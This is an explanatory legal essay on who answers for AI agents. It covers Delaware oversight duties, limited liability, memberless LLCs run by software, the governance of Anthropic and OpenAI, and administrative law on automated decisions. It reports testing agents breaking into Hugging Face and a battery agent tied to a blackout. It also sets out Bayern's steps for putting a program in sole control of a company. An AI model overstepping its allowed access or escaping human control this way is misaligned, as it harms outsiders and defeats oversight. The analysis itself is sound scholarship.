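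Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule on directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). According to *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026), a shareholder must show that the directors either never put a reasonable reporting system in place, or had one and consciously ignored it or its warnings. In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

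*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company had to recall all its products and lay off a large part of its workforce. Its board had no food-safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, and the minutes did not show that managers had told directors about earlier bad test results. Blue Bell argued that its managers followed food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream company, so the board itself had to monitor it.

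Few such cases reach trial. Before taking any testimony, a shareholder usually has to describe specifically what the directors knew, often from board minutes alone, and must also explain why the board cannot fairly decide for itself whether to sue. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's blog, describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers as perhaps the first of its kind against a public company director to be tried. The trial began in July 2025 and the parties settled on its second day. A trial of Blue Bell's directors ended in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), their testimony about the company's reporting system caused surprise in court, but the directors would probably win.

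Delaware's Court of Chancery has allowed one oversight claim against Boeing's directors to proceed and dismissed another. The first followed two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and it ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. Boeing responded to the crashes by creating a board safety committee and having managers report on safety at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of another 737 in flight. Shareholders sued again, citing "dozens of alleged red flags", but the court dismissed the claim, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

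The court dismissed that claim on August 13, 2026. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards, explains that a warning counts only if it is "sufficiently similar" to the later disaster. The court also refused to treat the large number of safety reports as proof that directors had ignored them. This is sensible because the opposite rule would reward boards for asking fewer questions. But a board can therefore satisfy the duty with thorough monitoring, even if that monitoring fails to prevent an accident.

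### AI agents as a board-level risk

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that opaque AI systems are hard to monitor, and hard to investigate after something goes wrong. As of May 2026, they knew of no Delaware court that had decided an oversight claim about AI.

AI agents would probably count as mission critical for a developer that sells little else, and for the energy-services firm if its whole business is running other people's batteries. They probably would not for a supermarket that lets an agent answer complaints. The law firm Akin Gump warns in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* that scattered checks by operating staff do not satisfy the duty and that a board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company.

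The shortage of specific rules for AI agents may weaken these claims, because judges are much more likely to find bad faith when directors ignore a legal obligation than when they accept a business risk that turns out badly. Blue Bell had food-safety law to follow and Boeing had aviation law, whereas a board with no safety regulations to monitor has an easier defence.

Companies also increasingly use AI to decide which risks to report to the board. Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. If software omits a warning from the directors' monthly summary, the directors have not consciously ignored it, because they never saw it. A shareholder would have to challenge their decision to rely on the software, and would need evidence that they knew it was unreliable.

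On the facts now public, a shareholder would have a difficult case against OpenAI's directors over the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff saw the warnings of May and June, but a claim against the directors would need evidence that the warnings reached the board. The case would be different if a similar break-in happened during another test, because the directors know about the one in July and a court would want to see what they did in response.

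None of this gives the clinic a claim. Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, and a shareholder who sues for a breach sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The money from Boeing's 2021 settlement went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own cases. Outsiders benefit only if the fear of such a suit makes directors more careful. The duty also lets directors accept a serious danger to outsiders if it is lawful and they think it is good for the business, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law, even for profit.

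### Limited liability and a cheap precaution

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners normally lose no more than they invested when the company can't pay its debts. It lets people buy shares in a business without checking every decision its managers make. It also leaves others to bear the losses the company can't cover, including outsiders like the clinic, which, unlike a bank, had no chance to negotiate for protection beforehand.

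Suppose a large company sets up a subsidiary with $20 million in assets to run AI agents. The agents have a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. But the subsidiary cannot pay more than $20 million, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $0.2 million.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
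|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $1 million |
| Expected harm to everyone | $5 million | $0 |
| Subsidiary's expected liability | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Total expected cost to society | $5 million | $1 million |
| Total expected cost to the subsidiary | $0.2 million | $1 million |

The precaution would leave society $4 million better off but the subsidiary $0.8 million worse off. A court applying the Learned Hand test would call the subsidiary negligent for leaving it out, because it costs $1 million and prevents $5 million in expected harm, but the victims would still be at least $480 million short of full compensation. Strict liability would not help, since the subsidiary would still have only $20 million. The subsidiary would need $100 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

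The calculation assumes that the owners care only about the money at stake in the subsidiary, but many would also worry about the group's reputation or the subsidiary's future profits. The problem is smaller for the largest developers. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so a $500 million judgment would not bankrupt it. Limited liability matters most for small deployers and for disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

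Courts are reluctant to "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. The claimant must usually show that the owner ignored the company's separate existence, for example by mixing its money with their own, and that the arrangement led to fraud or a similar injustice. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a cab injured a pedestrian. The cab's owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. A company could divide a fleet of AI agents in the same way.

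If the parent could pay the full $500 million, the precaution would be worth buying once the chance that a court would pierce the corporate veil and reach the parent's assets was about one in six. Victims can also sue the parent for its own carelessness, which doesn't require piercing the veil. Limited liability protects people and companies as owners, but if the parent's engineers designed the agent or set its permissions, the parent may be liable for that work.

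### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software could already control an American company with no human members. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) noted that Bitcoin lets a program hold money without a bank account in anyone's name, and suggested that an LLC could give such a program a legal form. This would need no new law, unlike Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company or the algorithmic corporation.

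In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out four steps for putting a program in control of an LLC. A founder creates the LLC and becomes its only member, the equivalent of a shareholder. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the LLC does whatever the program decides. Next the founder transfers the program and its equipment to the LLC, and finally resigns. The program now controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, though the program itself is still not a legal person.

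Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that many statutes define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so a court would not let one continue without members. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions. New York's LLC law describes circumstances in which a company with no members continues to exist, although it sets a default time limit for finding a new member. Scholars writing for Technical.ly agree that some states allow an LLC with no human member, for example after all the partners have died. Bayern relies on the wording of statutes, not on a court decision about a company run by software, so it remains uncertain whether a court would accept such a company.

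The founder may not need that step. Two LLCs could each become the other's only member before the founder leaves both. Or an LLC could have 1,000 members, chosen almost at random, and require 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder paid 20 of them to promise always to vote no, nobody could overrule the program. Bayern believes Scherer accepts the practical point, which makes their disagreement narrower than it looks. American courts generally leave a company's internal rules to the state where it was formed, so only one state would have to allow such an arrangement.

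In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki accepts much of this analysis and is alarmed by it. LoPucki argues that companies controlled by algorithms would prosper first in crime and other antisocial business, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. The article adds that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move if one jurisdiction tightens its rules. LoPucki writes that "the survival of the human race may depend" on stopping such entities. The concern about unknown controllers has become stronger in the United States since March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed there from a rule that would have required them to report who owns or controls them.

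Bayern's 2021 book argues that the idea is, in the words of the American Law Institute's notice, "not as scary as it might sound". One reason is that a memberless LLC is still subject to ordinary regulation, and a state can ask a court to dissolve it. It may even be easier to sue than software without a company, because it has a registered address and perhaps some assets. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that such a company would be above the law, but it is less convincing about preventing harm. Dissolving a company does not switch off its program, and penalties may do little to deter a program that has no members to protect.

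A more ordinary abuse seems likelier in the near term. A person could give an LLC a risky agent and $10,000, arrange to be paid in advance, and resign. If the agent then caused an accident, the victims would have no parent company to sue, and the LLC would have very little money. Their best hope would be to find the founder and show that he or she had been careless in releasing the agent.

### Who controls Anthropic

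Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they exist to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. The other two have unusual structures that are supposed to make directors take the mission seriously.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets only shareholders enforce this duty, not the people affected. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on November 20, $2 million would have bought about 22,500 shares.

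Anthropic filed the form on October 26, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the share sale had closed, which put the following structure into effect.

| Class of share | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
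| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders normally choose them. According to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), buyers of Class A shares generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote follows the Class A vote. That share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

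Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has room for five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock and choose their own successors. The four current trustees are the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. In a family trust, the heirs can complain to a court about a negligent trustee, but members of the public cannot do this with Anthropic's trustees.

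According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought an agent was dangerous, they could advise the company or replace directors, who could then replace the executives. This might work over months, but it would be a poor way to stop an agent that is already causing harm.

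The trust also lacks full control over one of the four board seats that make up its majority. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Without that board seat, the trust can freely choose three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders normally elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and they can at least deny it a majority of its own choosing.

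Anthropic's executives therefore answer to a board, and most of the board's members answer to trustees whom nobody outside the trust elects. On other matters the founders can outvote everyone else. Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, have no general vote. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over its financing and unpaid rent, but that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

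### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit controls it, which gives public officials a role they lack at Anthropic. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit is all of humanity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

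Under these commitments, the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing that the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

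The committee's power depends on what it is told. In June 2026, on-call staff decided that OpenAI's hacking test could continue after an alarm, and a committee that meets periodically cannot review every such decision. Its clearest power is over releases, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

OpenAI's directors answer to the nonprofit, whose board answers mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Voters in both states elect those officials, which gives OpenAI a democratic link that Anthropic's trust lacks. The link is weak because few people choose an attorney general for the candidate's views on AI, and nobody outside the two states has a vote. OpenAI's commitments may also change. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because the structure was getting in the way of selling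 shares to the public.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees could meet similar resistance if they tried to replace its leaders, and employees may also have a formal vote on one of the trustees' four board seats.

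## What does administrative law demand of agencies that use or regulate these systems?

A company may generally do anything the law does not forbid, but a public agency needs legal authority to act. Administrative law enforces this limit. Suppose a health inspector closes a café. A statute must give inspectors the power to close cafés, and the inspector must use it for the purpose the legislature intended. The inspector normally has to tell the owner what is wrong, listen to the answer and explain the decision. The owner can often appeal to a tribunal, which looks at the facts again and can replace the decision with its own. The owner can also ask a court for judicial review, in which judges decide whether the inspector acted lawfully, not whether they would have closed the café themselves.

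When a benefits office runs an AI agent that can stop people's payments, these rules protect those people. The rules also protect an AI developer that a regulator is investigating.

### Who may decide

A legislature that gives a power to a minister rarely expects the minister to use it personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a British food company objected that an official rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted as the minister's, partly because the minister had to answer for it to Parliament. American courts similarly let senior federal officials delegate decisions to their staff unless a statute forbids it. But in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that officials may not delegate decisions to outsiders without permission from Congress.

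An AI agent is not a person in law, so it is neither a member of staff nor an outsider. If it is only a tool, the official who uses it still makes the decision, and nobody has delegated anything. That reasoning is convincing when software adds up a claimant's income, but much less so when a contractor's AI agent gathers the evidence, weighs it and stops a payment before any official has opened the file.

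A statute can settle whether a computer may make an official decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, takes a similar approach in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). It tells departments that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under legislation, and that the statute must also nominate a human being, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law then treats the system's decision as that person's. The note is inconsistent about whether the nominee must be human, since it also allows an agency that is a legal person to be nominated.

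Discretion remains a problem even when an official is nominated. Many statutes call for judgement, for example about whether someone has made reasonable efforts to find work. An official with discretion has to consider each case and may not simply apply a fixed formula to everyone. OPC warns that automated systems can break this rule by applying predetermined criteria inflexibly. A language model can take unusual facts into account better than older software, but it may also give two people with the same facts different answers, which is unfair in another way.

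### The letter that nobody meant to send

*'It is a bad look'* recounts the case of Joseph Pintarich, who in November 2014 owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After speaking to both men, a tax officer typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office wrote that it had sent the letter in error and gave him 14 days to pay about $361,000 in interest.

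Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest and could not reverse the waiver. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), ruled against him by two judges to one. All three thought that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the letter to express. Australia's highest court refused that October to hear an appeal because the appeal had too little chance of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

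Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. He thought this letter met that test, which would exclude a tax demand from a dog catcher. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without reading it, missing a typing error. He warned that the majority's view could let an agency disown what it had sent by pointing to what its official had been thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because agencies increasingly rely on automation.

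The ruling could hurt somebody whose claim an AI agent has refused. Australia's main statute on judicial review applies to "decisions", so the agency might argue that the court has nothing to review because no human reached a conclusion. If the law lets an agency stop a benefit only by deciding to, the claimant could reply, with good reason, that the agency had no power to stop it because nobody decided. Australians can also go to court by other routes that depend less on the word "decision".

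It is uncertain whether, or how far, *Pintarich* applies to AI agents. The tax office had built its template to send letters, not to make decisions about interest. An agency that uses an AI agent to process benefit claims intends the output to count as a decision, and a court could treat that intention as enough to make it one. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article about the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision". A statute that names a responsible official would avoid the question.

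### Reasons that a court can test

American courts judge a federal agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. A court can set the action aside if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived". English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and courts may require reasons when fairness calls for them.

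AI agents make stated reasons harder to trust, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any result, and that justification may have little to do with what led to the result. A court therefore needs records made at the time of the decision, including the data the agent read, the instructions it had and the rule it applied. An ordinary activity log can hold all of this, and people can read it without understanding how the model works internally.

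### Current rules in four places

In April 2025 the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's benefits. Agencies had to test these systems, assess their effects, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal, or stop using them. Senior officials could grant waivers. The instructions do not bind the states, which run much of the American welfare system. An internal memorandum like this also does not normally give the public a right to sue.

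The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules so that organisations may automate most significant decisions about people, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. An agency that has a clerk approve every result therefore has an incentive to call the clerk's involvement meaningful.

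The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract, a law with safeguards or the person's explicit consent allows them. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculates credit scores is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only recommends stopping a benefit. The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for systems that public bodies use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

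Australia has the strongest reason to regulate automated decisions. In 2016 its government introduced Robodebt, a scheme that estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income and then billed them for welfare it had supposedly overpaid. A royal commission reported on the unlawful scheme in 2023. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the government has still not committed to safeguards for automated decisions. A bill from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, would require agencies to tell people when automation determined an outcome and would give officials the power to override it. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the attorney-general will lead that work. Robodebt caused harm using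 only simple arithmetic, which supports the view that the problem lies in how governments use computers and has little to do with AI.

### How organisations lose track of blame

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, defend a version of that view. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people attribute it to something that cannot bear it, such as an AI system. This misattribution hides what Matthias calls a responsibility gap. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the organisation around it, and are never an inevitable result of using AI.

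Schmitz and Bryson start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials follow written rules, keep records and obey superiors, and in return they carry little personal blame for decisions that comply with the rules. This makes it possible to trace responsibility up the hierarchy to politicians whom voters can remove. The arrangement works only because people care about promotion, disgrace and prison. An AI system may respond to incentives one day and stop the next, since its operator can rewrite its instructions or delete its memory. Punishing it would be pointless, so Schmitz and Bryson would give it the same standing as an office's procedures, which shape what officials do but are not held responsible for it.

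One proposal sets three conditions for using AI in government. Agencies must keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, and staff must be able to check that the system is working correctly. Agencies should also use AI only where it does not make them worse at carrying out the law or at keeping government stable over the long term. The last condition reflects a worry about uniformity. Among a hundred caseworkers, one may question a bad instruction, whereas a single AI system will apply it to everybody.

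An official can check the system without understanding the model. If software lists where two documents disagree, for example, an official can read both and see whether the list is right. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that such checks are always feasible in government, but this is the weakest part of their case. Comparing two documents takes minutes, but an official who receives 500 proposed benefit cuts a day, each based on several databases, will approve most of them unread.

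In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) imagines a city that buys one AI platform to coordinate traffic, electricity, policing and budgets, and later lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols increase where recorded crime is high, the extra patrols record more crime, and the platform sends more patrols. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the platform balanced its goals. Even a diligent reviewer of its outputs could not fix the problem, because the choices that mattered were made earlier, about what to optimise. Santoro would have legislatures and city leaders set limits on those choices beforehand, and would require vendors to show how their systems comply before they win a contract.

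Santoro's hypothetical example fits Schmitz and Bryson's thesis better than it first appears to, because the city chose the goals and chose to let the platform adjust them. Likewise, an agency that uses an agent knowing its staff cannot check the work has chosen to go without checks. But the example also shows why naming a responsible official, as Australia's drafters recommend, is not enough. The official could become what Schmitz and Bryson, borrowing from the researcher Madeleine Elish, call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. To avoid this, the official needs the time and information to judge the agent's work, and the power to switch the agent off.

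### One wrong match and three lost benefits

Imagine an American state runs a single data platform for a welfare department, a housing authority and a transit agency. A contractor's AI agent searches the platform for undeclared income and marks people as ineligible. One night it confuses Ruth, who is unemployed, with a well-paid woman of the same name. By morning Ruth has lost her welfare payment, her rent subsidy and her free bus pass. The agent has made the same kind of mistake with 200 other people.

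The state has probably broken the law, and would have done so even if the agent had been right about Ruth. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and offer them a hearing before it stops their payments. Under a 1988 federal statute, an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching its records against a federal database must normally verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting a federal benefit. If the record of Ruth's supposed job came from such a database, someone should have checked it first. The bus pass may have no legal protection if the transit agency can withdraw it at will.

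Ruth asks the welfare department why her payment stopped. The letter gives only a "change in circumstances" as the reason, which is too vague for her to contest. The department knows little more because the contractor treats its matching method as a trade secret. Even without the method, the name of her supposed employer would be enough for Ruth to spot the mistake, and the department could have written a right to obtain the name into its contract.

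Courts have started to deal with secrecy of this kind. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had treated them unfairly by using a company's secret formula to help decide whom to dismiss. The judge thought the company could keep its formula secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores in dismissals. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated decision. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Either approach would probably get Ruth her answer, though perhaps only after months without rent money.

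Even if the welfare department accepts the mistake and restores Ruth's payment, the false entry stays on the shared platform, so the agent reads it the next night and stops the payment again. The welfare department cannot change the entry, and the housing authority and the transit agency only read it. The state's computing office can change it but has no authority over eligibility. Ruth is stuck because no official has both the knowledge and the power to correct the record. This is what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, though an ordinary database with the same division of powers would have produced it too. In Britain or the EU, Ruth could demand a correction under data protection law, and the organisation that corrected the entry would normally have to tell the others that had received the false information. An American state could get much the same result by putting one official in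 charge of shared records.

Ruth can also ask for a formal hearing, but it will help her only if the hearing officer may disregard the agent's finding and has other evidence, such as a statement from the employer. After that she can go to court, where a judge can order the department to pay, but her landlord may have evicted her by then. The other 200 people would have to go through the same steps unless a lawyer brings a class action or the state looks for them. With a good log, the state could find them in an afternoon with a single search for everyone the agent had marked on the same grounds.

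### Asking questions of the developers

Regulators of private companies also need legal authority, and most of theirs is older than AI agents. In the United States, one of the broadest powers is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) authority to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

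The ban on unfair practices can protect people who never dealt with the company. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), fraudsters used a company's website to create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The company had not properly verified who owned the accounts, and a federal appeals court held it responsible for an unfair practice even though others had committed the fraud. A developer that releases an agent without reasonable safeguards might be held responsible in a similar way. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this precedent less well, because the direct victim was a business and OpenAI was not selling the models it was testing. The FTC would have an easier case if a company had advertised safeguards that it did not have.

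On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

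None of this means that either company broke the law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. After investigating, the FTC may close the case, negotiate a settlement or bring a formal complaint that it has to prove. Even if it wins, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 made it harder to recover money for victims. An order to change how the company works is more likely. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

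The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is at an even earlier stage. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the ICO announced on October 8 that it had made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of agents. It had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute, whose hacking exercise had affected real organisations. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence about agents.

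| Action | Stage in October 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | Investigation, gathering documents and testimony | No finding |
| State attorneys general against OpenAI, over the safety of its chatbot | Lawsuit filed on October 14 | Allegations that the states must prove |
| ICO questions about agents | Enquiries | No finding |
| ICO and xAI, over its Grok chatbot | Formal investigation | No finding |
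| ICO supervision of ten other developers | Two years of scrutiny | Changes to data practices, made or promised |

Only the last of these has changed what companies do with people's data, and the ICO achieved that by negotiation. The ICO can impose large fines, but it has authority only where personal data is involved. It could ask what an agent read inside somebody else's systems, but a blackout that spoiled vaccines would be outside its remit unless the agent had also mishandled personal data. The ICO calls compliance with data protection law "a minimum threshold" for developers and deployers of agents, but a dangerous agent could meet that threshold.

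Officials can also pressure companies without using a formal power. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by announcing that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. Under American law, an announcement cannot impose such a duty on a private company unless a statute or contract supports it. A company under FTC investigation has good reason to comply anyway, but an informal demand is hard to challenge in court, and the next administration can drop it without explanation.

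### How far a regulator can go

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court made it riskier for American agencies to stretch old statutes to cover new technology. The case arose because the federal fisheries agency had told herring fishermen to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not clearly allow this. For 40 years, courts had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

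If the FTC declared it "unfair" to test a hacking agent with an open internet connection, a court would decide whether the statute covers this without owing deference to the FTC's reading. The FTC could still rely on earlier rulings, which *Loper Bright* left in place. The decision also did not change how courts review agencies' factual findings, so a court should still give weight to an agency's evidence that a safeguard was inadequate. *Loper Bright* matters most for broad new rules based on a few words in an old statute. A regulator that wants to license AI agents or inspect data centres will usually need a new statute.

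A regulator can also decide to do nothing, and the people harmed can rarely force it to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff and money. Congress can override this by passing a statute that specifies when the agency must act. English courts also give regulators broad discretion. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not have to reach a final ruling on every complaint.

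The clinic could therefore ask the FTC to act against the energy-services firm, but if the FTC declined, the clinic could not realistically challenge the refusal. The same discretion lets an agency choose its targets. Anthropic warned in its filing for the share sale that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for its executives' testimony appears to confirm this. A company can object in court that an investigation has an improper purpose, but it seldom wins. The remedy for a misdirected investigation, or for a failure to investigate, is mostly political.

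A government that lacks staff and expertise might prefer to have private bodies inspect AI agents or keep a registry of them. American law permits this if a government agency supervises those bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that phone companies pay into so that rural and poor Americans can afford a connection. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private nonprofit company to estimate how much the fund will need. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three, because the company only advises and the FCC makes the final decision.

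By the same reasoning, Congress could require agents to register with a private body like the one in the workshop scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, as long as a public agency could overrule a refusal. A private inspector could test a model and recommend that the government block it, but the developer would have a strong constitutional objection if the inspector could block it on its own authority. The supervision does not have to be very active, so a public agency could have final authority over every agent in the country and almost never use it. Under the FCC's rules, for example, the figures based on the company's estimates take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

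## Who can stop an agent that runs on many machines?

A regulator's order to stop an AI agent works only if someone can carry it out. Override power is the practical ability to stop or change a running system, and the party that has it is often not the one at fault. On the night of the blackout, both the energy-services firm and the cloud company could have switched off the firm's battery agent. The cloud company had done nothing wrong and probably did not know what the agent was for.

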